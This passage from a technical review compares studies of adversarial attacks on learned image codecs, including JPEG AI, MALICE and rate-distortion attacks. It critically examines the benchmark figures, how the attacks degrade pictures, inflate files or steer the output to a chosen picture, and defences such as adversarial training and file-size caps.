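so the change shrinks as the coefficient grows. With n = 0.03, a coefficient of 0.01 changes by about 0.029, one of 1 by 0.011 and one of 4 by only 0.0005. Large coefficients describe edges and outlines, where a change would show. In the finest detail no coefficient exceeds 1, so the formula can reduce a change there by a factor of 2.7 at most. T-MLA also gives each scale its own limit on n, from 0.097 for the finest detail down to 0.030 for the coarsest.

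The attacker chooses two PSNR values in advance, one for the altered photograph and one for its reconstruction. The loss is

|PSNR(x∗, x) − Q_in| + |PSNR(f(x∗), x) − Q_out| + λ · Σ|n|,

and its last term keeps most noise values near zero. Kalmykov and colleagues call the attack "targeted" because it aims at these values; it does not aim at a particular picture. They set Q_out to 25 decibels and Q_in to 50 or 55, depending on the codec. One photograph takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor with the fastest of the three codecs.

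| Codec | PGD, altered photo | PGD, decoded | T-MLA, altered photo | T-MLA, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng 2020 | 40.2 dB | 8.9 dB | 55.8 dB | 25.0 dB |
| Cheng 2020 with more attention | 30.7 dB | 6.4 dB | 49.1 dB | 25.2 dB |
| LIC-TCM | 34.4 dB | 11.0 dB | 54.3 dB | 25.7 dB |

The table does not show that T-MLA is the better attack, because although T-MLA is much harder to see, PGD damaged the pictures far more. Both attacks lowered the PSNR by almost the same amount on the first two codecs, about 31 decibels on the first and 24 on the second. T-MLA caused a clearly larger drop only on LIC-TCM, a codec that combines convolutions with a transformer.

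It is fairer to compare attacks that do equal damage. Kalmykov and colleagues ran APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, on Cheng 2020 with the Kodak photographs. Like T-MLA, it left the decoded pictures at about 25 decibels, but its altered photographs were at 42.1 decibels. T-MLA needed a perturbation only about a fifth as strong. This evidence is weaker because APGD did much less damage than plain PGD, which suggests that it was poorly tuned for codecs.

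The attack may be weaker on saved photographs than in these results, because the published algorithm does not round the altered photograph before giving it to the codec. An ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, and at 55.8 decibels the typical change is 0.4 of a level, so saving the photograph would erase part of the perturbation.

The damage was greatest in smooth pictures. On the Kodak set, the correlation between a picture's local complexity and the damage was −0.63 for Cheng 2020 and −0.68 for LIC-TCM. On two more varied datasets, the correlation was only −0.24.

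### How JPEG AI compares with other learned codecs

Attacks on JPEG AI matter more because manufacturers will build it into phones and cameras. Kovalev and colleagues published the first large study of its robustness in November 2024, before the standard was final. They tested versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1, each at two operating points. The high operating point compresses better, using a more complex decoder with attention, and the base operating point is faster. For comparison, they attacked other learned codecs on four datasets. They computed the gradients on JPEG AI's core network and measured the damage with and without its optional filters.

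JPEG AI did relatively well. Version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1, colour errors shrank with each version, and the base operating point was more robust than the high one. CDC was the least robust codec.

Bychkov and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, extended this work into NIC-RobustBench, whose March 2026 version covers 47 variants of ten codec types, including JPEG AI 7.1. The benchmark took about 25,000 GPU hours. It combines six objectives with eight attacks, including PGD, FTDA, SSAH and variants of MADC, which adjusts each step to preserve the input's quality score. Robustness hardly differed between the five datasets, which are Kodak, street scenes from Cityscapes, 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, ImageNet and CLIC, a set of high-resolution photographs.

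| Objective | Quantity that the attacker increases |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Distance between the altered image and its reconstruction |
| Reconstruction, brightness only | The same distance, ignoring colour |
| Source reconstruction, brightness only | Distance between the clean image and the altered image's reconstruction, ignoring colour |
| FTDA | Distance between the two reconstructions |
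| Added noise | Size of the change in the reconstruction after subtracting the change in the input |
| File size | Bits per pixel |

The next table ranks the codecs by ΔVMAF under the reconstruction objective, from most to least robust. The last column gives δVMAF, the loss of reproduction quality. All figures are averages over the attacks and each codec's quality settings.

| Codec | ΔVMAF, reconstruction | ΔVMAF, FTDA | δVMAF, reconstruction |
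|---|---|---|---|
| Minnen 2018 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Ballé 2018, hyperprior | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Cheng 2020 with more attention | 4.0 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Ballé 2018, factorized | 4.3 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| Minnen 2018, simplified | 6.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, high | 7.7 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| LIC-TCM | 9.0 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, base | 9.7 | 12.0 | 3.3 |
| ELIC | 11.9 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Cheng 2020 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
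| QRes-VAE | 15.2 | 15.7 | 9.8 |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 23.3 | 6.1 |
| CDC | 40.1 | 45.8 | 23.9 |

JPEG AI is in the middle, and its high operating point is now ahead of the base one, the reverse of the 2024 result. On Bychkov and colleagues' SSIM scores, however, the base point does better, as it did in 2024. At the highest quality setting, the reconstruction attacks produced a δSSIM of 0.30 for the high operating point and 0.20 for the base one. A manufacturer could not use this evidence to choose between the two on robustness.

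Neither study attacked a conventional codec such as JPEG, so neither can say whether moving to JPEG AI makes users less safe.

The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of score. On the highest-quality version of QRes-VAE, PGD had a ΔSSIM of −0.11, which would make the codec look robust, but FTDA reached 0.72. On JPEG AI's high operating point, also at its highest quality, FTDA had almost no effect, while a variant of MADC did serious damage. Bychkov and colleagues think this may be because some attacks keep only the sign of the gradient, which speeds up the search on some codecs and sends it in the wrong direction on others.

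Results on the choice of objective are just as easy to misread, because studies compare the decoded picture with different references. Kurihara and Sun compared it with the clean original and found that pushing it away from the altered input was the weakest of three objectives. Bychkov and colleagues found that this objective caused the greatest loss of SSIM, but their δSSIM compares the decoded picture with the altered input, so it measures the same difference that the objective increases.

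### Does better compression mean less robustness?

Bychkov and colleagues found that attacks worked better on larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between model size and the average effect of the attacks. They suggest that extra parameters give an attack more to exploit. The correlation is strong, but the 47 variants are not independent, since variants of one codec share a design and often a size.

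A codec can compress well without ranking last for robustness. Kovalev and colleagues found that JPEG AI needs less than half as many bits as Minnen 2018 for the same VMAF score. JPEG AI was also less robust than Minnen 2018 in the later benchmark, which fits a trade-off between compression and robustness. But the codecs that compressed best in Bychkov and colleagues' own tests are scattered across the robustness ranking. ELIC, which led at the lowest bitrates, ranks ninth. In the middle range, the leaders were LIC-TCM, which ranks seventh, and the Cheng 2020 variant with more attention, which ranks third. QRes-VAE, which led at the highest bitrates, ranks eleventh.

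Bychkov and colleagues also attribute vulnerability to generative design, which they see in CDC, HiFiC and QRes-VAE. They argue that these codecs depend on a latent for the whole image, so a small shift affects the whole picture. CDC and HiFiC are also large, which makes the effect of generative design hard to separate from that of size. QRes-VAE is more vulnerable than ELIC, which is similar in size. But QRes-VAE counts as generative because it is a variational autoencoder, and Chen and Ma also describe Minnen 2018 and Ballé 2018, the two most robust designs in the ranking, as variational autoencoders.

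Another claim is that within a codec family, the versions that compress most are the most robust. Chen and Ma's results support this, as do the figures for Cheng 2020, whose ΔVMAF under the reconstruction objective rises from 3.9 at the lowest quality to 26.7 at the highest. But for JPEG AI's high operating point, ΔVMAF falls from 16.9 to 1.4 as quality rises, and ELIC and LIC-TCM follow the same pattern. JPEG AI's SSIM scores, however, are worst at the highest quality, so whether the claim holds for JPEG AI depends on the measure.

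### Attacking a codec without having a copy

Chen and Ma found that a perturbation made for one Kodak photograph did similar damage when they added it unchanged to others, so an attacker may be able to compute one pattern and reuse it. The attack transferred weakly between different architectures, perhaps partly because they had not designed it to do so.

Attacks transfer much better between versions of one codec than between different codecs. Kovalev and colleagues found that perturbations made on one bitrate setting of JPEG AI worked well on others, especially when transferred from lower bitrates to higher ones. They also found that perturbations transferred between versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1. Bychkov and colleagues found the same pattern within other codecs, and some transfer between codecs, including from less robust ones to JPEG AI.

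The evidence from Kovalev and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that attacks could work against proprietary versions of JPEG AI. The versions they tested came from one development project, while a phone maker might train an encoder with a different design on different photographs. None of these studies tested such an encoder.

An attacker with no similar codec to practise on has few effective options. Bychkov and colleagues tried two well-known black-box attacks, NES and Square Attack, which only submit images and observe the results. Both did negligible damage, even with 10,000 attempts per image.

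### Why would anyone do this?

An attacker has to supply the image, and all they get is a spoiled picture. Anyone who can alter a photograph before compression could usually ruin it directly. The advantage of an adversarial perturbation is that the damage appears only when someone opens the compressed file. A person can inspect the altered photograph, find nothing wrong, archive a compressed copy and delete the original. Decoding and checking each file before deleting the original could prevent this.

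Researchers often reply that the decoded picture may go on to another system, such as an object detector in a car. Bychkov and colleagues tested whether attacks aimed only at picture quality also harm such systems, and the effect was mostly small. Classification accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points for 34 of the 38 codec variants, and it rose for several. They describe the effect on object detection as significant, but the F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, fell by more than 5 points for only five variants. QRes-VAE at its highest quality was the clear exception, losing 19 points of classification accuracy and 17 of detection F1. Attackers who want to mislead a classifier do far better by targeting the classifier itself.

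The more convincing reply is that codecs can fail without an attacker. Lu and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as stress tests that find regions where a codec is unstable, and ordinary use can reach those regions too. Bychkov and colleagues show an unaltered photograph from a public collection that JPEG AI decodes with errors much like those in attacked pictures.

People also recompress images repeatedly as they edit and share them. When Chen and Ma compressed photographs 50 times in a row with Ballé 2018, the images developed severe distortions that closely resembled the effects of their attack. As with the attack, the damage was greater at higher quality settings. Fifty rounds of ordinary JPEG compression produced no such distortions.

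## Making the compressed file larger

Unlike an attack on picture quality, an attack on file size doesn't have to affect the decoder's output, because the encoder and the entropy model determine the number of bits before decoding. The decoded picture may look right even though the compressed file takes far more storage or bandwidth.

### What a latent value costs

If the entropy model predicts a latent value with probability p, the entropy coder needs about

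−log₂ p bits

to store it. A value with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a value with probability 1/1024 costs 10. Adding up these costs over all latent values gives the approximate size of the file.

The toy codec from the opening section stored the latent (7, 2) in 5 bits. The file would be this size if the model assigned the 7 a probability of 1/8 (3 bits) and the 2 a probability of 1/4 (2 bits). Brightening all four pixels by 4 levels turned the 7 into an 8. If the model assigns the 8 a probability of only 1/1024 (10 bits), the file grows from 5 bits to 12.

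The attacker can use this sum as the loss and look for the perturbation within the budget that raises it most. The gradient passes only through the encoder and the entropy model, so the attacker doesn't need the decoder.

Attacks on picture quality do not reliably make the file larger. *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used PGD to attack the picture quality of six codecs. At high quality settings the files grew, but at a low setting they shrank to between 72% and 97% of their normal size. Kurihara and Sun also saw files shrink at lower settings. Bitrate can rise as a side effect of steering the output towards a chosen picture. Liang and colleagues also mention a backdoor, planted during training, whose trigger worsens compression.

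### MALICE

In *MALICE*, Liu and colleagues attacked six codec designs at six quality settings each, using the estimated bitrate as the loss. With full access to the codec, they made files up to 56.3 times as large.

The black-box attack computed the perturbation on a small substitute network trained to imitate JPEG compression, and relied on the perturbation also working on the actual codec. The files grew to at most 1.95 times their normal size. With this method, an attacker without a copy of the codec could therefore at most double someone's storage bill.

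Liu and colleagues also proposed a more robust codec, which combines attention modules with a factorized entropy model, the simplest kind. A factorized model learns its probabilities during training and uses the same ones for every picture. Most newer codecs use a hyperprior, a second latent that adjusts the probabilities to each picture. The adjustment makes ordinary files smaller, but it also lets an altered picture change the probabilities. They gave it up and used attention to recover some of the lost compression. They report a better balance between compression and robustness than existing codecs had.

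Zhu and colleagues' results support the choice of entropy model. The table shows their PGD attack on bitrate, with the attacked file's size as a multiple of the clean file's and changes in PSNR as percentages of the clean reconstruction's PSNR.

| Codec | Size, low quality | PSNR, low quality | Size, high quality | PSNR, high quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 1.58 | −2.0% | 2.44 | −17.7% |
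| Ballé 2018, hyperprior | 2.62 | +1.0% | 5.34 | −17.3% |
| Minnen 2018, simplified | 2.48 | +0.2% | 17.73 | −20.2% |
| Minnen 2018 | 19.15 | +0.9% | 10.60 | −19.7% |
| Cheng 2020 | 3.04 | −0.7% | 14.79 | −10.9% |
| Cheng 2020 with more attention | 2.27 | −1.1% | 3.73 | −8.4% |

At low quality, the attack barely harmed the pictures. The losses at high quality look worse than they are, because Zhu and colleagues compared the output with the clean original, and their budget allowed perturbations that by themselves lowered PSNR to around 30 decibels. Cheng 2020 normally reached 35.1 decibels, so a loss of 10.9% leaves about 31.3, and a codec that reproduced its perturbed input perfectly could have shown a similar loss.

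Other codecs fared worse in the benchmark by Bychkov and colleagues. The bitrate objective does not measure picture quality, yet it produced a higher ΔVMAF than the reconstruction objective on nine of twelve codecs. Minnen 2018, the codec that best resisted reconstruction attacks, was the most vulnerable to attacks on bitrate.

### Why the ratios are hard to compare

Liu and colleagues' figure of 56.3 is about three times Zhu and colleagues' 19.15, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the first is the worst of 36 combinations of codec and quality setting and the second is the worst of 12. Zhu and colleagues also took 40 PGD steps, while *MALICE* used 600 steps of an iterated fast gradient sign method. The number of steps may matter little, since Kurihara and Sun's 40-step PGD attack did slightly more damage to one factorized codec than the 600-step attack had, with a loss R + λD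 of 1.66 against 1.61.

The clean bitrate in the denominator matters more, because a codec that compresses ordinary pictures better looks more vulnerable even if its attacked files are the same size. At the low setting, Minnen 2018 needed 0.19 bits per pixel for clean pictures, so a ratio of 19.15 means about 3.6 bits per pixel under attack. The file for a photograph of 768 × 512 pixels would grow from 9 kilobytes to 179, compared with 1,180 for the uncompressed image. A less efficient codec that needed 0.38 bits per pixel for clean pictures and the same 3.6 under attack would have a ratio of only about 9.6.

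The same problem affects comparisons between quality settings. Minnen 2018's ratio is lower at high quality (10.6), but the clean files are larger. If a clean file took 1 bit per pixel, the attack would add 9.6 bits per pixel, compared with about 3.4 at the low-quality setting.

The ratio of attacked to original file size can be a misleading way to compare codecs. Zhu and colleagues altered pictures with a single gradient step against Minnen 2018, then compressed them with both that codec and H.266, a conventional video standard that can also store still images. Minnen 2018 went from 0.19 to 0.56 bits per pixel, a ratio of 2.9, while H.266 went from 0.04 to 0.15, a ratio of about 3.8. H.266 looks weaker by this measure, but it added less than a third as many bits, and its attacked files were about a quarter of the size. Zhu and colleagues give no figure for random noise of the same strength,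 which also takes bits to store, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the design of the perturbation.

Very high ratios are only plausible when the clean files are tiny. A ratio of 56.3 takes a file from 0.1 bits per pixel to 5.6, but it would take one from 0.5 to 28, more than the 24 bits per pixel of an uncompressed colour image. The wording can also be confusing, as when Zhu and colleagues describe their worst case as a "19.15 times increase". That figure is the attacked size divided by the clean size, so the increase is 18.15 times. Reporting the clean and attacked bitrates would avoid all of these problems.

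### Attacking rate and picture together

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, do report the rise in bits per pixel instead of a ratio. They also let the attacker combine two goals:

maximize γᵣ · R(x∗) + γ_d · D(x∗) while ‖x∗ − x‖ < ε.

R is the bitrate, D is the distortion of the decoded picture, and the weights γᵣ and γ_d determine whether the attack targets the bitrate, the distortion or both. Suppose one perturbation gives 5 bits per pixel and a distortion of 100, and another gives 1 bit per pixel and a distortion of 1,000. With γᵣ = 1 and γ_d = 0.0002, the first scores 5.02 and the second 1.2, so the attacker prefers the first. If γ_d is raised to 0.02, the scores become 7 and 21, and the attacker prefers the second. A negative γ_d gives an attack that enlarges the file while protecting the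 picture. Wu and colleagues classify *MALICE* as this kind of attack.

The experiments covered six attack directions, from targeting bitrate alone to targeting distortion alone, on eight codecs and the Kodak photographs. The budget for the perturbation was 0.001 in an averaged L2 norm. If that means the mean squared change, as in Chen and Ma's attack, a typical pixel value changes by about 8 brightness levels.

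An attacker often doesn't know which quality setting the victim will use, and a perturbation made for one setting loses much of its effect at others. Wu and colleagues therefore built a second version of their attack that targets six settings at once. It uses a weighted sum of the six objectives and keeps adjusting the weights to give the most weight to the settings where the attack has made the least progress.

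The table gives averages over all quality settings and attack directions. Distortion appears to be the mean squared error in brightness levels, so a value of 2,158 would correspond to a typical error of about 46 levels.

| Codec | Extra bpp, setting known | Extra bpp, setting unknown | Extra distortion, setting known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2,158 |
| Ballé 2018 | 1.66 | 0.47 | 522 |
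| Minnen 2018 | 8.52 | 1.16 | 649 |
| Cheng 2020 with more attention | 1.53 | 0.50 | 434 |
| Song 2021 | 1.84 | 0.72 | 1,796 |
| Cai 2022 | 7.64 | 5.25 | 311 |
| Zou 2022 | 12.50 | 1.43 | 180 |
| LIC-TCM | 3.94 | 0.46 | 1,427 |

Ballé 2016, the only codec in the comparison with a factorized entropy model, had the smallest rise in bitrate and the largest in distortion. Zou 2022, which is built mainly from transformer blocks, had the largest rise in bitrate and the smallest in distortion. A test of only one attack goal would have ranked one of them as the most robust codec, Ballé 2016 for bitrate or Zou 2022 for distortion.

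Song 2021 and LIC-TCM lost the most picture quality under certain mixed attacks, even more than under attacks aimed only at distortion. Combining the goals therefore does not always mean trading one off against the other. Other researchers have also tried joint attacks on learned video codecs.

When the attacker didn't know the quality setting, the attack added nearly nine-tenths fewer extra bits on Zou 2022, but only about a third fewer on Cai 2022. Cai 2022 and Song 2021 are variable-rate codecs, which use one set of weights for every quality setting. Wu and colleagues conclude that such codecs are more vulnerable to this attack because their settings share weaknesses. That would matter in practice, since Lu and colleagues consider adjustable networks particularly attractive for real products. But the evidence on bitrate comes largely from Cai 2022. The rise of 0.72 bits on Song 2021 is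 smaller than the rises on Minnen 2018 and Zou 2022, which train a separate network for each setting.

### Where the extra bits come from

An attacked file can be large because the latent values are unusual, or because the hyperprior causes the entropy model to predict the wrong ones. Suppose a latent value is 5 and the model predicts a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Encoding the value takes about 1.4 bits if the curve is centred on 5, but about 18 bits if the altered picture moves the centre to 0.

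Wu and colleagues separated the two causes by replacing parts of the attacked codec's data with their clean counterparts. They did this for the attack on bitrate alone. The table gives the resulting bits per pixel.

| Codec | Full attack | Clean hyperprior, attacked latent | Attacked hyperprior, clean latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2018 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Minnen 2018 | 13.7 | 0.8 | 13.5 |
| Cheng 2020 with more attention | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
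| Song 2021 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Cai 2022 | 16.6 | 0.7 | 16.6 |
| Zou 2022 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 19.9 |
| LIC-TCM | 7.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

In Minnen 2018, Cai 2022 and Zou 2022, nearly all the extra bits remain when the attacked image's latent is replaced with the clean photograph's. The attack enlarges the file mainly by ruining the codec's prediction of the latent, and hardly needs to change the latent itself. The two causes contribute about equally only in Ballé 2018.

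Minnen 2018 predicts each latent value partly from its neighbours, but this dependency does not explain its high bitrate under attack. When Wu and colleagues replaced the neighbour information with clean data, the bitrate stayed at 13.7. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, interpreted earlier bitrate attacks as a sign that such dependencies make a codec fragile.

The 20 bits per pixel reported in Zou 2022 is close to the 24 of an uncompressed image, so the codec has almost stopped compressing. If a figure this high is an estimate made by summing −log₂ p, the real file can differ in size, because practical entropy coders handle extremely improbable values with limited precision or special codes.

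Wu and colleagues blame the distortion on a layer called inverse generalized divisive normalization (IGDN), which multiplies each value in the decoder by a factor computed from the values around it. They measured how much each layer enlarged the difference between the clean and attacked pictures, and IGDN enlarged it most. The two codecs without this layer, Cai 2022 and Zou 2022, also had the smallest rises in distortion, but they differ from the others in other ways too, so the layer measurements are stronger evidence.

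Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, reduces the problem, but it has to include the right kind of attack. After Wu and colleagues trained Minnen 2018 on distortion attacks alone, their joint attacks still added 3.75 bits per pixel on average. Training on bitrate attacks reduced this to 0.38. Zhu and colleagues used adversarial training to cut their worst ratio from 19.15 to 1.44, but the codec's loss on ordinary pictures rose by 34%.

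### Who pays

The attack harms whoever stores or transmits the file, who may never look at the picture. An online photo service that recompresses uploads would pay for the extra disk space, and someone sending pictures over a metered connection would pay for the extra data. At the bitrates in Zhu and colleagues' worst case, a million 768 × 512-pixel photographs would take 179 gigabytes instead of 9.

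Anyone with an account can waste a service's storage without an adversarial attack, by uploading more pictures or by uploading pure static, which no codec compresses well. An adversarial perturbation is useful when the pictures have to look ordinary, either to pass a check or to get other people to choose and compress them.

Slower decoding is a less convincing harm. The number of latent values normally depends on the picture's dimensions, so the decoder network does the same work for an attacked file. Only the entropy decoder has more bits to read. Bychkov and colleagues recorded timing for both clean and attacked images in their benchmark, but they don't report the attacked times separately, so the size of the delay is unclear.

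### A cap on file size

The obvious defense is to limit the file size. Encoders can already do this, because users often have a fixed amount of storage or bandwidth. Lu and colleagues define the task as minimizing distortion while keeping the rate R below a target. JPEG AI's encoder first picks a model that comes close to the target, then adjusts its parameters and re-encodes the picture until the size fits.

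A cap on file size limits how much storage an attack can use, but the encoder then has to lower the picture quality to stay under it. The repeated encoding also takes time. An attacker who knows the cap could plan the attack around these effects.

Sometimes no quality setting will make the file small enough. Zhu and colleagues' attack caused the largest relative increase at the second-lowest of eight quality settings, where the file took 3.6 bits per pixel instead of 0.19. Only one lower setting remains, and it is unlikely to make up that difference. The encoder would then have to shrink the picture, reject it or switch to another codec. H.266 would be a reasonable fallback, judging by the 0.15 bits per pixel it needed for pictures altered to attack Minnen 2018. However, that was a weaker, single-step attack and was not designed against H.266.

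Trying several settings also offers some protection, because a perturbation made for one setting works less well at another. Wu and colleagues' attack on all settings at once removes much of this protection, at least for a codec like Cai 2022. Faster encoders predict the right setting from the picture instead of trying several. Lu and colleagues warn that these predictions can miss the target size on pictures unlike the training data, and an adversarial image may well be such a picture.

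None of these researchers tested an attack on a codec that limits file size. The closest experiment that Wu and colleagues mention is by Cao and colleagues, who increased the distortion while holding the bitrate constant. A limit on file size would not stop that attack.

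## Making a codec output a picture the attacker chose

The attacks described so far either ruin a photograph or enlarge its file. In the kitten scenario of 2017, the attacker wanted the receiver to see a particular picture, such as a payment request. Liang and colleagues first achieved this with full-size photographs in May 2026. Their attack alters a 768 × 512-pixel photograph so that a learned codec decodes it as a different photograph.

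### From digits and number plates to whole photographs

Chen and Ma had already steered the output of Ballé 2018, but only in tiny pictures or small areas. When they attacked handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, the decoded digit looked more like the attacker's target than like the original. They thought the method would be hard to apply to large photographs, which contain many objects and far more pixels. A Kodak photograph has about 500 times as many pixels as one of their digits.

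For large photographs, they suggested changing only a small area that draws attention, such as a face or a line of text. In street scenes from Cityscapes, they changed the numbers on a car's licence plate in the decoded picture. The attack worked better when they also allowed some perturbation around the plate, because each decoded pixel depends on a neighbourhood of input pixels.

### Why ordinary PGD gets stuck

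Liang and colleagues minimize the squared error ‖f(x + δ) − q‖² within the budget ε, where f is the codec, x is the source photograph, δ is the perturbation and q is the target.

PGD nearly always succeeds against classifiers, whose output is nothing like their input. A codec's output is almost the same as its input, so f(x) = x + η, where η is a small error. As long as this holds, the direction in which PGD moves the pixels is approximately

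q − (x + δ + η) ≈ q − x.

Following the gradient therefore only makes each pixel more like the target. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 in the source and 180 in the target, and the budget is 20 levels. PGD raises the pixel to 120, where clipping stops it. The codec returns about 120, which is 60 levels short of the target.

When this has happened to every pixel, the altered photograph is

x + clip(q − x, −ε, ε).

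Liang and colleagues call this the lazy example. Both it and its reconstruction look like the source with a faint watermark of the target on top. If the source and target differed by 60 levels everywhere, a budget of 20 levels would raise the PSNR between output and target only from 12.6 to 16.1 decibels.

The derivation has a gap, because a function's output can stay close to its input and still change sharply when the input changes slightly. For example, x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Real codecs also amplify some small changes, or the attacks on picture quality would not work. Tracking the perturbation during an attack gives better evidence that PGD gets stuck.

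### Two regions and three stages

Liang and colleagues divide all possible images into an identity region, where the codec's error η is far smaller than the distance between source and target, and an amplification region, which contains all other images. For an attack to succeed, the altered photograph must be in the amplification region, because it has to resemble the source while its reconstruction resembles the target. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which set no numerical boundary between the regions.

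Their more substantial claim is that a successful attack goes through three stages. In the "lazying" stage, the altered photograph quickly approaches the lazy example. In the "oscillating" stage, it moves back and forth nearby until it enters the amplification region, which does not always happen. In the "refining" stage, it moves away from the lazy example as the attack searches the amplification region for a point where the codec turns the perturbation into the target picture.

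To track these stages, they compute the cosine similarity between the current perturbation δ and the lazy perturbation clip(q − x, −ε, ε), and call it the lazy cosine similarity. A value near 1 means the attack is still close to the lazy example. For example, if the lazy perturbation is (20, 20, −20, −20), a current perturbation of (20, 20, −20, 20) has a similarity of 0.5.

They ran PGD for 500 steps on the LALIC codec. With a step size of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels, the similarity rose to 0.822 by step 17 and was still 0.782 at step 93. It then fell to 0.272 by step 300 and 0.207 by step 500. The attack had reached the amplification region, but its steps were too large for it to settle on a good point, and the decoded picture was poor. With half that step size, the similarity peaked at 0.818 and was still 0.741 at the end, so the attack stayed near the lazy example. These figures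 come from one pair of photographs and one random start, so they illustrate the three stages but don't show how common those stages are.

In a follow-up published in August 2026, Liang and colleagues suggest that the amplification region is shaped like a thin, winding tube. Small steps can follow the tube's bends, but a large step lands outside it. This shape is a hypothesis, but the follow-up also uses the supposed thinness to repair attacked images.

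### A step size that shrinks

The attack needs large steps to find the amplification region and small ones to stay in it. Liang and colleagues therefore change PGD in only one respect. At step t, the step size is

αₜ = α₀ · k^⌊t/P⌋,

where α₀ is the initial step size, k is the decay factor, P is the number of steps between reductions, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. They set k to 1/2 and P to one-fifth of the total number of steps. In an attack of 500 steps that starts at 0.01, each pixel value moves by about 2.6 levels per step for the first 100 steps, 1.3 for the next 100 and only 0.16 for the last 100.

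*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) had already used shrinking steps in Auto-PGD, an attack on classifiers that starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. The benefit was modest. Across 43 classifiers trained to resist attacks, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for a strong version of PGD with fixed steps. With two other loss functions, the gain was between 1 and 2 percentage points.

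### Twenty-two sources and two targets

Liang and colleagues attacked the codecs LALIC (2025), DCAE (2025), CCA (2024) and HiFi-VRIC (2022). HiFi-VRIC appears to be the variable-rate codec listed as Cai 2022 in Wu and colleagues' bitrate experiments. Liang and colleagues used two of the 24 Kodak photographs as targets, one for each orientation, and the other 22 as sources.

The default budget was ε = 0.08, and the main experiments used three random starts. The attacks took 500 steps on LALIC, 5,000 on HiFi-VRIC and 40,000 on DCAE and CCA. Attacks that only spoil the picture usually need tens or hundreds of steps.

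The best results came with a larger budget of 0.10 and the longest runs, which for LALIC meant 1,500 steps. With these settings, the average PSNR between the decoded picture and the target was 23.2 decibels on LALIC (a typical error of about 18 brightness levels), 20.1 on DCAE (about 25), 18.3 on CCA (about 31) and 21.9 on HiFi-VRIC (about 20). LALIC was the easiest to manipulate, since it gave the closest match after the fewest steps.

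The receiver would therefore see a rough version of the target. In one set of runs, the CLIP similarity to the target was 0.68 to 0.84, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 when a defence made the attack fail. That is enough to change the apparent subject of a photograph, but may not be enough for a payment request, where every digit of the account number has to be legible. The experiment didn't test this case, since both targets were ordinary photographs.

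To test the schedule, they varied the factor by which the attack divides its step size at each reduction. A factor of 1 gives ordinary PGD. The table shows the PSNR to the target in decibels. These results apparently use the default budget, since the values are lower than those above.

| Step size divided by | LALIC | DCAE | CCA | HiFi-VRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary PGD) | 14.7 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
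| 1.5 | 18.4 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 20.2 |

Halving the step size adds 2.9 to 4.1 decibels, and the exact divisor matters little. Liang and colleagues call the schedule indispensable, but that is too strong for HiFi-VRIC, where ordinary PGD reached 17.8 decibels, slightly more than the full method achieved on CCA. They also compared their attack only with fixed-step PGD, so Auto-PGD might have worked too, although it did less damage to a codec than plain PGD in Kalmykov and colleagues' tests.

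### Would anyone notice?

The budgets are large for a manipulation that Liang and colleagues describe as stealthy. A budget of 0.08 lets each value change by about 20 brightness levels and 0.10 by about 25, compared with 8 for the usual budget of 8/255. If every value changed by the full amount, the altered photograph's PSNR would be 21.9 decibels at 0.08 and 20.0 at 0.10, compared with 30.1 at 8/255. On LALIC, the altered photograph could therefore be further from the source than the decoded picture is from the target.

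The actual changes may be smaller, but Liang and colleagues measured only how close the output was to the target. They did not report how visible the perturbation was or test it on viewers. In their August follow-up, they used budgets of 6/255 to 16/255 for attacks that only spoil the picture, but again used 0.10 for the attack that produces a chosen picture. Lu and colleagues point out that budgets vary widely between codec studies and that there is no common test protocol.

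Reducing the budget can make the attack easier to see. With small budgets and few steps, the altered photographs showed a clearer watermark of the target, because the attack had stayed near the lazy example. The decoded pictures were also worse. On DCAE, extra steps hardly helped when the budget was too small.

The size of the compressed file is another warning sign. The table gives averages for the attack at ε = 0.08, with file sizes calculated for a 768 × 512 pixel photograph.

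| Codec | Clean bpp | Attacked bpp | Clean file | Attacked file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALIC | 0.111 | 2.615 | 5.5 kB | 129 kB |
| DCAE | 0.106 | 0.986 | 5.2 kB | 48 kB |
| CCA | 0.720 | 4.612 | 35 kB | 227 kB |
| HiFi-VRIC | 1.030 | unknown | 51 kB | not finished after 300 seconds |

A service that normally stores such photographs in 5.5 kilobytes could easily flag one that takes 129. On HiFi-VRIC, the sender would notice before the encoder produced a file, because it was still running after five minutes. The August follow-up estimates this codec's bitrate at 11.1 bits per pixel with a budget of 0.10. That would make a file of about 548 kilobytes, nearly half the size of the uncompressed photograph.

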